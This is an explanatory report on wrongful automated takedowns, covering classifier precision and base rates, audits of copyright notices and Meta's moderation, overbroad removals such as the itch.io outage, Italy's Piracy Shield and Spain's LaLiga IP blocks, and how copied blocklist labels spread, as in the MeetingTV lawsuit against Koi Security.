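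The accuracy a classifier needs depends on both the threshold and the base rate. In the scan of a million pages, an agent that catches 98.4% of phishing needs a false positive rate of at most about 0.4% to reach 20% precision, and at most about 0.025% to reach 80%. In the queue of user reports, an agent with a false positive rate of 10% easily meets both thresholds.

But precision is an average over all of an agent's flags, while the threshold applies to each page. An agent whose flags are right 91% of the time may be nearly always right about fake bank logins and right only half the time about delivery forms. The agent therefore needs a probability for each page, which a model's confidence score may not provide.

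In one case from Li and colleagues, four agents assessed a plain error page at an address that repeated the word "wells", as in the bank Wells Fargo. Two agents called it phishing and two called it legitimate. In the second round, the two that had said legitimate saw the others' arguments and changed their answers, although the page contained no new evidence. The judge then ruled it phishing with a confidence of 0.88. The verdict was correct, but the four agents' agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent checks would have been.

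Even if 0.88 were an accurate probability on a test set that is half phishing, it would not be accurate where the share of phishing is different. Odds of 88 to 12 on that test set mean the evidence is about 7.3 times as likely to come from a phishing page as from a legitimate one. In the scan, where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.7%. A company like Doppel, whose system starts takedowns automatically above a confidence threshold, would need to recheck what its scores mean whenever the mix of pages changes.

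### What an audit of copyright notices found

Someone has to check real takedowns to find out how often they are wrong, because tests on prepared datasets cannot show this. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) did so for copyright, where rights holders were already sending millions of requests. Its data are from 2013, long before language-model agents, but the senders faced a similar problem, since their software had to decide whether material on a page matched what they were protecting.

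The researchers started with 108 million removal requests from May to October 2013, held in a public archive called Lumen. Nearly all had gone to Google's web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random, and a team of law students compared the work named in each request with the material targeted for removal.

In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One request meant to protect the singer Usher's music targeted the film *The House of Usher*. Another, for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests had this fault.

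People usually quote a larger figure from Urban and colleagues, who found that 28.4% of the requests raised questions about their validity. That share includes the clear mismatches, requests that did not properly identify the work or the material, and possible cases of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. The researchers say they could not call all of these requests invalid without investigating further, so the true error rate could be well below 28.4%.

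The error rate could also be higher than the researchers could detect. In 26% of cases, the reviewers could not examine the targeted material, often because it was already gone, so they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the requests it had rejected, so the archive is probably missing some of the worst ones.

Over 95% of the requests came through a Google programme for trusted senders, which required a record of accurate notices. Yet one large enforcement company, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. These mistakes did little damage, since there was nothing left to remove, but they suggest that nobody was checking the list of targets. Urban and colleagues point out that senders had little reason to check, because they faced little or no penalty for a mistaken request.

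Human senders did no better. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One person sent more than half of the requests, and without them the share was 36.8%. Karaganis told TorrentFreak (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*) that human senders were "even worse on average", and that the problem with automation was that its volume made meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

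Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consists mostly of notices to Google, so it can't support claims about piracy notices in general. That is a fair point, and Urban and colleagues make it themselves. Google helped fund the work, but they report that it had no say in the methods and did not review the results before publication. The audit is good evidence about automated requests to one search engine in 2013, but its error rate can't be applied to phishing takedowns in 2026.

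### Meta's newer figures, and an older one

Meta now audits its own removals on Facebook and Instagram. It randomly samples content it has acted against, has each item relabelled as violating its rules or not, and uses the results to estimate precision.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the first worldwide results. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to the passage that Social Media Today quotes.

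All of these figures describe the same removals. Nearly everything people post is legitimate, so the 0.1% is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even so, up to about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a third measure, the estimated number of items that Meta's software or reviewers wrongly removed. For that quarter, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts Meta's counts at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than half a million mistakes a day.

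The number of mistakes can also change while the rate stays steady. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes the rate of mistakes in the fourth quarter of 2025 as consistent with the quarter before, but reports that false positives rose by over 100%. Both could be true if Meta removed far more content overall.

Meta has since moved more of this work to newer AI systems. In November 2026, it said that these systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, while employees told the Guardian that the systems often remove posts they should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both claims, which can both be true. If one in ten human removals is wrong and the 13% applies to wrongful removals, about one in eleven of the new systems' removals would still be wrong.

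An older internal figure from Meta is hard to interpret because nobody says which rate they mean. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, write that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". Read literally, that is a false positive rate of 77%, which would mean Meta was deleting most of what Arabic speakers posted. Another EFF article and *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* both describe the algorithms as incorrectly flagging posts 77% of the time. The latter traces the figure to an internal document from December 2020.

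The more plausible reading is that 77% of the flags were wrong, a precision of 23%. If one post in a thousand had been terrorist content and the algorithms had caught 98.4% of it, a false positive rate of only 0.33% would have produced that result. Either way, the figure is six years old and comes from a leaked document whose method is not public, so it is weak evidence about Meta's current systems. It does show that a platform's overall precision may not reveal that most flags are wrong for some group of users.

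### Why appeal counts are not error rates

Companies that don't publish audits often publish the number of appeals they receive. Cloudflare received 840 counter-notices and appeals against about 416,000 phishing actions, a rate of 0.2%, but this doesn't show that the other 99.8% of the actions were correct.

The 840 appeals are consistent with very different error rates. If 1% of the actions were wrong, about 4,160 owners had a reason to appeal, and about one in five did. If 10% were wrong, about 41,600 owners had a reason to appeal, and only about one in fifty did. Some of the appeals may also have come from phishers trying to get a page back, in which case even fewer honest owners appealed.

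Wrongly targeted owners are counted only if they appeal. To do that, they have to notice that the page is gone, find out who removed it and why, learn that they can appeal, and decide that it is worth the trouble. If half of the owners drop out at each of these four steps, only one in sixteen appeals. A small shop owner with no technical help is more likely to drop out than a large company, so the count also underrepresents small owners.

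Copyright is the clearest example of why few objections do not necessarily mean few errors. The service providers that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally described counter-notices as impractical and seldom used. Many targets lacked the information to respond, and those who did respond exposed themselves to legal risk. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare or its customers acted on 67,941 copyright reports about hosted content, and there were no counter-notices. If 4.2% of those reports had been clear mismatches, as in the 2013 sample, about 2,850 removals would have been wrong without any formal objection. The two sets of notices are too different to treat that figure as an estimate, but it illustrates how many errors could go unchallenged.

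Successful appeals are more informative. If reviewers judge them correctly, each one is a confirmed mistake, so their number sets a minimum for the total number of mistakes, though not a maximum.

### What a random sample would measure

A random sample avoids the problem because it includes owners who never complained. Cloudflare could draw 1,000 of its 416,000 phishing actions, have people inspect the evidence for each, and count the mistakes. They would find about 10 mistakes if 1% of the actions were wrong and about 100 if 10% were, so chance would be very unlikely to make one rate look like the other. At a true error rate of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way.

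The sample has to come from all completed removals, including the ones the agent was most confident about. The agent must also save what it saw so that reviewers can check it later. Urban and colleagues could not examine the material in a quarter of their cases, and phishing pages disappear much faster than pirated films.

The reviewers can be wrong too. An internal Facebook document describes an investigation into posts by one user, El Sokkari. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that the staff who had reviewed a set of these posts wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. If the same staff had audited those removals with the same instructions, they would probably have approved most of them. Reviewers in an audit should therefore not know what the agent decided, and some should come from outside the company.

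A single overall sample can also miss mistakes that mainly affect a small group. York and McSherry want companies to audit their systems regularly, with particular attention to less widely used languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. Operators of takedown agents might separately sample groups such as small shops on shared hosting, resellers and sites in languages their staff do not read.

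Sampling removals measures precision, but measuring how much phishing the agent misses requires a sample of the pages it left alone, which takes much more work. In the scan of a million pages with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the agent misses only 16 phishing pages, so reviewers would have to check about 62,000 unflagged pages, on average, to find one.

Every wrongful removal also counts as one mistake in calculating precision, whether the agent took down the potter's delivery form or the domain that four thousand traders depend on. An auditor would have to record separately how many people each removal affected.

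## Removals that reach beyond their target

A scope error happens when somebody judges one thing harmful and removes something larger. They may find one harmful page and take down its whole domain, an IP address that many sites share, or an entire service. A hold on stallhouse.example over one real phishing page would be a scope error, even though it would count as correct in an audit of precision.

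Registrars make scope errors because they can only suspend a whole domain, not remove a single page. A company with more precise tools can also make these errors if an employee or an agent uses them on the wrong target.

### How a fan page took itch.io offline

In December 2024, the marketplace itch.io offered more than 200,000 independent video games. One of its users had posted a page about Funko Fusion, a game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. Leaf Corcoran, the founder of itch.io, described the page as a fan page with screenshots and links to the game's official site. Funko said the page imitated the game's development website.

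Funko uses BrandShield, a company whose software searches the web for imitations of customers' brands. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) quotes Corcoran's account of what happened. Five or six days before the outage, Corcoran received reports of "fraud and phishing" from itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. Corcoran removed the page, disabled the uploader's account and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed the case, but iwantmyname never replied.

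Early on 9 December, Corcoran got an alert that the site was down and found the domain's status set to "serverHold". When the registrar didn't answer emails to its abuse and support addresses, Corcoran complained on social media. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* reports that the domain was working again by about 7 am US Eastern time, after several hours down. The servers had kept running, and people could still reach the site by typing in its numeric address.

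The registrar, iwantmyname, gave a different account in a statement to the games site Polygon, quoted in PinkNews' *says it was shut down by Funko* (2024). It said it had reinstated the domain after the customer "finally responded to our notice". According to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*, the registrar's owner later told Corcoran that the earlier reply had never arrived. Both could be telling the truth, since emails get lost. Corcoran also complained that iwantmyname gave no final warning. He guessed that an automatic system had disabled the domain after a set number of days because nobody had closed the ticket.

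Even though the email was lost, an employee or a simple script could have opened the reported address just before the hold took effect and found nothing left to remove. The page had been gone for about five days by then.

It is also unclear who set the hold, since registries, not registrars, set the "serverHold" status. The registrar, iwantmyname, may have asked the .io registry to act or may have used the wrong label in its control panel.

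BrandShield says it asked for one page to be removed and that the service providers chose to take down the site. But it sent one of its reports to a registrar, which could only contact the customer, as iwantmyname did, or disable the domain. BrandShield also told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*). Even if that is right, a page can infringe a trademark without being phishing. Corcoran suspects that BrandShield alleged phishing to get a faster response than a copyright notice would.

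AI's role is uncertain. The OECD's *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the outage to a malfunctioning AI system, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of news stories, many of which drew on itch.io's own posts. BrandShield's chief executive told the Verge that the company's threat hunters and lawyers decide what to do about the AI's findings. If they did so here, a person approved the phishing report. BrandShield's software found the page, but nobody has shown that it labeled the page as phishing or sent the report.

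### How one phishing report disabled Cloudflare's storage

Two months later, Cloudflare made a scope error that affected its own service. On 6 February 2025, an employee was handling a report about a phishing site stored on R2, the company's file-storage service. Instead of disabling only that site's storage, the employee disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every request to R2. Cloudflare (2025) published a minute-by-minute account.

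The employee made the mistake at 08:12 UTC. By 08:14, every R2 upload and download was failing. Cloudflare's video and image services, which rely on R2, stopped accepting uploads, and about three-quarters of queries to its Vectorize database failed. The outage lasted 59 minutes. Customers lost no stored files, although some lost part of their activity logs.

Engineers needed 28 minutes to find the cause and another 31 to fix it. Their first attempt failed because the internal tool for re-enabling services depended on R2. They had to find colleagues with deeper system access, who restored the gateway by hand.

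A person made this error, and Cloudflare's description of it mentions no AI system. But the abuse team's software should have blocked the command. Cloudflare labels the accounts that run its own services, but the software did not check for those labels before letting an employee disable a product. It did stop staff from blocking Cloudflare's own hostnames, but that check did not cover disabling products.

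Cloudflare announced seven fixes:

| Fix | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make the system refuse to disable services that run in Cloudflare's own accounts | Done |
| Remove the option to disable products from the abuse team's screen until it has better safeguards | Done |
| Set up every new internal account so that the system recognises it as Cloudflare's | In progress |
| Let only a small group of senior staff disable products when the system has not recommended it | In progress |
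| Require a second person's approval for such actions | In progress |
| Extend the hostname check to cover Cloudflare's own products | In progress |
| Move internal accounts into a new structure that groups them under one organisation | In progress |

The fourth and fifth fixes suggest that the employee went beyond what the software recommended, though Cloudflare does not say so directly. If so, following the software would have been safer. Most of the fixes would also restrain an agent because they limit what the tool can do, whoever uses it, while additional training would have helped only the employees who received it.

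### Why blocking one address can block thousands of sites

Internet providers can block a site by refusing to carry traffic to its IP address. This works even if the site has no domain name, as with some servers that feed pirate streaming apps. But websites rarely have an address to themselves. A CDN such as Cloudflare receives requests for many sites at the same address and uses the domain name in each request to select the site, so a provider that blocks the address cuts off all of them.

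*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, found that fewer than 0.2% of domains have an IPv4 address (the older and still standard kind) to themselves. A single address can serve millions of domains. One of the researchers works at Cloudflare, which has an interest in discouraging address blocks.

Their figure counts domains, so it is compatible with an older one that counts addresses. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) reports that almost half of the addresses on several security blocklists hosted only one domain, and concludes that blocking them did little collateral damage. But if a blocklist has two addresses, one hosting a single site and the other hosting 100,000, half of its addresses host only one site, yet blocking both would cut off 100,001 sites. The typical address on a list is therefore a poor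 measure of the harm, nearly all of which can come from a few heavily shared addresses.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Football leagues want pirate streams blocked during the match, because a block the next day is worthless to them. Italy uses a platform called Piracy Shield for this, which the communications regulator AGCOM has run since February 2024. Approved rights holders enter the IP addresses and domain names they want blocked and upload evidence. Internet providers must then block them within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check the request first, so the rights holder in effect decides what gets blocked. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the request's accuracy.

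Two mistakes became widely known in the first year. In February 2024, rights holders had a Cloudflare address blocked, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On 19 October 2024, a rights holder requested a block on drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Both services failed in Italy for several hours, and some users had problems into the next day because their systems had stored the blocked result.

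Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, looked for less prominent victims. AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks, so the researchers used a copy leaked on GitHub. Whoever posted it claimed that the data were random, but the researchers checked it against two websites where people can look up individual blocks, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian provider, and found it largely genuine. By June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6% were still blocked.

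They then searched internet records for other domain names that depended on an entry in the list, and found 7,114. Only 1,931 of these responded as websites. The researchers looked at each one and classified 510 as unrelated to streaming, 617 as streaming sites and 804 as unclear. The unrelated sites included hotels, restaurants and 19 Albanian websites that shared a single address. An Italian marketing company's site was completely unreachable from Italy.

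About 1% of the addresses on the list, 131 in all, accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites. Checking each address for other sites could have prevented most of the confirmed damage while leaving nearly all of the blocks in place. The true damage is probably greater, because the researchers could not see every domain and looked only for websites. They would have missed a company that lost the use of an app or a private server.

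Parliament amended the law in October 2024, and owners can now ask AGCOM to lift a block within five days if they show that there is no illegal activity. But an owner who cannot see the list may not know about the block. On average, affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days. The amended law also permits blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity without defining the word, so an address that hosts three pirate sites and two shops might qualify.

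In March 2025, AGCOM extended Piracy Shield to live films and television series. Glyn Moody wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that he saw no sign the Italian government had taken the criticism seriously.

### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spain's largest internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate football streams during matches. The football league, LaLiga, and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, which broadcasts the matches, had requested the order. The ruling lists 123 addresses, according to Coinerella's critical blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, but LaLiga and the broadcaster can add "successor" addresses on their own assessment. By March 2025, LaLiga's president reportedly said that around 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend. If both figures are right, the court saw about one in 25 of the addresses that providers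 now block.

The best measurements come from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that studies internet censorship. Volunteers run its app, which tests connections to a set of websites and records failures. For *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, OONI used results from January to June 2026. It generally counted an IP address as blocked if more than 90% of connections from a Spanish network failed within an hour, while fewer than 1% failed from a test point in Frankfurt. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

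The blocks affected 554,507 domains, about 6% of those tested. During most broadcasts, blocks on only 4 to 20 of the measured addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The affected domains included Amnesty International's Irish site, the Australian Senate's site and the download site for the Linux Mint operating system. The total also includes the pirate sites LaLiga was targeting.

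The damage was very uneven:

| Company whose addresses providers blocked | Blocked addresses | Affected domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare (London network) | 2 | 18,021 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 |

Cloudflare and Squarespace together had about 30% of the blocked addresses but 97% of the affected domains.

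OONI considers its total a lower bound, because it could detect blocks only on addresses that its volunteers tested. Some of its choices could also inflate the total. It started recording which domains used which addresses in May 2026 and applied those records to the earlier months, so it may have counted some domains that used different addresses at the time. It also counted any domain that a single network blocked even once. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, though the researchers say they conducted it independently. LaLiga has questioned the method.

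The number of blocked domains is a poor measure of harm. The Australian Senate loses very little if people in Spain cannot read its website during a match, but a Spanish online shop could lose an evening's sales.

LaLiga defends its IP blocking by saying that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, although Sommese and colleagues cite a LaLiga estimate of around €200 million. An alliance of sports bodies calls piracy an "existential threat to sport itself", according to News Media Coalition's *Spain’s Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy*.

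A season has 38 rounds of matches, so losses of €600 million a year come to about €16 million per round, or roughly €40 for each of 400,000 affected domains. If the blocks recovered all of that money, they would do more good than harm as long as the average domain lost less than €40 per round. If they recovered a tenth of it, the limit would be €4. Nobody appears to have measured how much the blocks recover or how much the domains lose. Even if the blocks recovered more than the domains lost, the money would go to football clubs and not to the shop owners who bore the losses.

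LaLiga also argues that its blocks have judicial backing and are not indiscriminate. In 2025, it called them "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services" and said that it had received no formal complaints, though it has a mailbox for them. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the blocks are precise, just as a low number of appeals does not show that few removals are wrong. Some providers, such as DIGI, show visitors a notice that cites the court order. On Telefónica's network, a blocked site may fail to load without a notice, so its owner has no reason to suspect that the cause is a block meant to stop football piracy.

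In November 2026 the blocks hit Telefónica itself. Van der Sar reports in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that the customer forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet brand, became unreachable on a Saturday night, reportedly even for Movistar's own subscribers. The forum was using two Cloudflare addresses that providers had blocked, but neither LaLiga nor Movistar has confirmed the cause. Earlier in the year, the blocks had also affected the US government's Freedom.gov portal, according to TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown*.

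The strongest argument for blocking IP addresses is that it may be the only practical option when a host ignores complaints or a pirate service has no domain name. A discussion paper from the European Union Intellectual Property Office, which OONI summarises, makes this argument but recommends blocking only during the live event and leaving out addresses known to be used for shared hosting. Spanish providers mostly follow the first recommendation, but clearly not the second.

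Leaving shared addresses unblocked could let pirates avoid blocking by moving to Cloudflare. Rights holders would then depend on Cloudflare to act against individual sites before the match ended. Cloudflare can tell the sites on an address apart, which an internet provider usually cannot, so it could stop a pirate stream without affecting anyone else. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Cloudflare would act quickly enough, and whether unrelated sites should be blocked if it doesn't.

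Spanish institutions have so far left the blocks in place. In October 2025, a committee of Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end them. *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster RTVE, said the blocks had resumed with the new season. In September 2026, *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (Bustos, 2026) described both the government and the judiciary as disclaiming responsibility for the effects on third parties.

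On 27 November 2026, Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear a challenge to LaLiga's piracy IP blocks from RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association. The court saw no "special constitutional significance" in the case and did not decide whether the blocks are lawful, according to Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. It also turned down an appeal by Cloudflare, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). RootedCON says it has no other legal routes within its reach in Spain, though it may still be able to apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

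### Removal by association

The unrelated sites in Spain become unreachable because they share an address with a pirate site at the time of the block. A site can also be harmed because of someone who previously used its address or domain name.

Companies often rent IP addresses, and a block stays with an address when a new company rents it. Using data from IPXO, a broker for such rentals, Sommese and colleagues found that 250 of the 1,012 IPXO addresses Piracy Shield was still blocking had gone to a different company since the block. Those companies were paying for addresses that did not work properly in Italy, and may not have known it.

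In May 2024, a Portuguese hosting company was using a server address, rented from the German host Hetzner, that Italian providers had been blocking since February. The company noticed that its emails to Italian customers were not getting through and asked Hetzner for another address, without learning that Piracy Shield was the cause. The disruption lasted 16 days and affected 325 domain names.

A domain can also stay blocked after it changes owners. In May 2026, a Paris court ordered several DNS services to block six domains that streamed pirated tennis. Van der Sar found in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* that the list had grown to 118 domains by late October and that nobody had removed any. Two of the domains now belong to TorrentFreak, the news site that published the article. The US government had seized another months earlier.

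Campaign expansion carries a similar risk if an agent relies on old records, because it may connect a new tenant to a criminal who left months ago.

When a platform removes an account, it also removes everything the account has posted. *Convicted in Five Minutes*, a personal blog post by rawveg, reports that in November 2025 YouTube terminated an animation channel with 650,000 subscribers and hundreds of videos for "spam and scam". The creator, known as Nani Josh, says that all of the videos were original and that YouTube rejected an appeal in about five minutes. Days earlier, YouTube's support account had told another creator that appeals are "manually reviewed". These details come mostly from creators themselves, and without YouTube's evidence an outsider cannot tell whether the channel broke the rules. But even if some of the videos were spam, YouTube could have deleted those and left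 the others up.

### What these cases have in common

Most of this damage happened because nobody checked how far the removal would reach, although the information was usually easy to get. A more accurate phishing detector would not have prevented it, since the R2 report did concern a phishing site and Spanish providers do block pirate streams. Cloudflare's software could have looked up who owned the gateway, and a DNS database can show many of the other sites on an IP address. For itch.io, somebody only had to open the reported page. An agent could make such checks in seconds before it acts, but one that only investigates whether a page is harmful would have no reason to.

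The removals also differ in how hard they were to undo:

| Case | Time to take effect | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| itch.io | Five or six days after the report | Several hours |
| Cloudflare's R2 storage | 2 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Piracy Shield | 30 minutes at most | Up to five days after the owner asks; about 320 days on average for affected domains |
| Spain's match-day blocks | Shortly before the match | Shortly after the match, automatically |

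Cloudflare recovered fastest because its own mistake harmed it directly. Its engineers received alerts within minutes and had the authority to reverse the action. Corcoran had to get a registrar's attention outside office hours, and had a large enough social media following to do it. The Portuguese hosting company never found out whom to ask.

Spain's blocks affect far more sites than the confirmed errors of Italy's Piracy Shield, but they end automatically, so owners get their sites back without having to discover the block or prove anything. In Italy, a block continues until somebody lifts it, and a mistake that affects only a few small sites can last for most of a year.

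## How a false label spreads through shared blocklists

A mistaken blocklist entry can be much harder to undo than a registrar's mistaken hold on a domain. To get a hold lifted, the owner has to persuade one company. A blocklist entry is copied by other lists, and many separate companies and networks act on the copies. The owner usually cannot identify them all.

### From one label to many blocks

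The process starts when a person or a bot labels an address dangerous. The label might come from a researcher's published report, a bot's scan of new domains or a form filled in by a user.

The label then spreads to other lists. PhishDestroy is a small non-commercial project that hunts phishing sites and cryptocurrency scams. According to its help page, it imports entries from more than 13 outside sources and sends the domains it has confirmed to more than 50 blocklists and security vendors, including Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. It also publishes its own list in seven formats, so anyone who runs a home ad blocker or a company firewall can subscribe by pasting in one web address.

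The recipients of a shared blocklist enforce its labels. PhishDestroy points out that vendors make their own blocking decisions, and some of them presumably look at the site first. But a home filter refuses connections to everything on the list without checking.

Finally, a copied label can return to its source and look like new evidence. The service VirusTotal shows what dozens of security companies' products conclude about a file or web address. PhishDestroy sends its findings to VirusTotal and to several of those companies, and it also uses VirusTotal's results to judge domains. If one of the companies has copied PhishDestroy's label, the copy looks like an independent detection.

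PhishDestroy's public risk score has a similar problem. A domain gets 40 points out of 100 for being on PhishDestroy's main list, 30 for being online, 20 if community feeds flag it, and 10 if at least two "independent feeds" do. A working website that PhishDestroy lists by mistake therefore starts at 70, and two feeds that copied the mistake could bring it to 100. PhishDestroy does not explain how it decides which feeds are independent.

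### What ten matching lists are worth

If 1,000 out of a million websites are phishing, a blocklist that catches 80% of phishing sites and wrongly includes 1% of legitimate ones will list 800 phishing sites and 9,990 legitimate ones. Additional listings are stronger evidence that a site is phishing when the blocklists are compiled independently than when they copy each other.

| Sites that appear on | Phishing sites | Legitimate sites | Chance that a listed site is phishing |
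|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Two independent lists | 640 | 100 | 86% |
| Three independent lists | 512 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Ten lists, nine of which copy the first | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

Each independent listing multiplies the odds that a site is phishing by 80 (80% divided by 1%). A copied listing leaves the odds unchanged, because the copying list would have included the site either way. Someone who looks up one of the 9,990 wrongly listed legitimate sites will find it on all ten lists, which is no more evidence of phishing than the first listing alone. If they assume that even three of the ten are independent, they will put the chance of phishing at 99.8%.

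Real lists don't all copy each other. In the comparison of three free blocklists from June 2025, two had no matches in common. But it is hard to tell whether a list copied an entry or added it independently, because a plain list of domains does not record where each entry came from. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* warns that even five detections out of 60 do not automatically mean something is bad.

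A takedown agent that counts detections is exposed to this mistake, and it can turn a false warning into a removal.

### MeetingTV v. Koi Security

The best-documented dispute over a copied label is now in a US court. On 30 December 2025, Koi Security, a company that checks browser extensions and other software for threats, published a report on a hacking group it called DarkSpectre. Koi linked the group to China and to 8.8 million infected browsers. One of the group's campaigns, "Zoom Stealer", used browser extensions to collect links, passwords and participant lists from online meetings.

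The report came with a list of indicators of compromise, which are domains and other traces that defenders can search for or block. One of the domains belonged to MeetingTV, an American videoconferencing and webinar startup, according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*.

Three days after Koi published its findings, the UAE Cyber Security Council, the country's national cybersecurity body, issued an advisory, *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026). The council cited only Koi's blog post, but it wrote that it "has observed" the campaign, so a reader could easily have taken the advisory for a second, independent sighting of DarkSpectre. The council attached a file of indicators, recommended blocking known malicious domains and asked recipients to pass the advisory on to subsidiaries and partners. The advisory's text doesn't mention MeetingTV,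 so it may have played no part in the company's troubles.

MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says he found out about Koi's report only because security products and internet providers began blocking his company. According to his account in Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, Koi had not contacted him before publishing. He asked several security firms why they were blocking MeetingTV, and one said it was relying on Koi's report.

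MeetingTV asked Koi to correct the report and contact the other vendors. On 12 February 2026, Koi removed one MeetingTV domain. Koi said the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that there was "no evidence that this domain is connected" to the group, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*.

Judging by Koi's explanation, the mistake could have happened without any AI. According to the UAE advisory, the Zoom Stealer extensions asked for access to more than 28 videoconferencing platforms. Their code may well have contained the addresses of both the platforms they spied on and the attackers' own servers. Anyone who pulled every domain out of the code would have collected both.

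Koi's list included other legitimate domains. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* describes a later analysis that started with 15 domains from the list and excluded eight as legitimate. Koi may have included those eight deliberately, since malware often sends stolen data through ordinary cloud services and an investigator may want to know about that traffic. But a firewall that imports the list will block all of the domains, whatever Koi's reason for including them.

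The blocking continued after the correction. Robertson told Axios that he had asked many vendors to remove MeetingTV's domains, and that most either didn't reply or indicated that their corporate customers would expect them to keep blocking. By early June, some vendors had lowered their label from malicious to medium risk. Robertson said that Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks were among those still blocking. Palo Alto Networks had bought Koi in April, so if Robertson is right, the company that owned the corrected report had not applied the correction to its own products.

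MeetingTV sued Koi and its four founders in federal court in Southern California on 18 March 2026, and added Palo Alto Networks as a defendant in May. It is seeking a retraction and damages, including punitive damages (Asokan, 2026, *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*).

MeetingTV alleges that Wings, Koi's AI platform, invented the connection and that Koi published it without enough human checking. Its main evidence concerns the browser extension that Koi presented as the link between Zoom Stealer and the wider DarkSpectre operation, which MeetingTV says it cannot find among the IDs in Koi's report. It also claims that Koi published the report to show off Wings during acquisition talks, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*.

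None of this proves that AI made the error. Axios reported in June 2026 that MeetingTV's court filings contained no direct evidence that an AI system had generated the disputed findings. A missing number could be a hallucination, or a person could have left it out of the list. Palo Alto Networks declined to answer Axios' questions about how Koi used AI. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) also treats the role of AI as an allegation.

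Koi asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argued that cybersecurity research is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV itself of being the hacking group. It also offered other explanations for the blocking, including old online complaints about MeetingTV and research by another security firm, Proofpoint, that had labelled the company malicious. Robertson says he resolved the Proofpoint problem quickly.

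Palo Alto Networks later filed its own motion to dismiss. It argued that researchers need protection from defamation claims when they make honest mistakes about matters of public interest, and called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", according to CTech.

The free speech argument has some merit. If any honest error could lead to a lawsuit, researchers would publish fewer warnings, and people with infected browsers would be worse off. Researchers can also have good reasons not to contact a suspect before publication, since a real criminal would use the time to hide. Neither reason would justify leaving a label in place once a researcher knows it is wrong, but MeetingTV's complaint is mainly about the original report and whether Koi checked it properly.

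Koi's point that it never called MeetingTV the attacker may matter in court, but it has little effect on what gets blocked, because a firewall uses the list of domains without the text around it.

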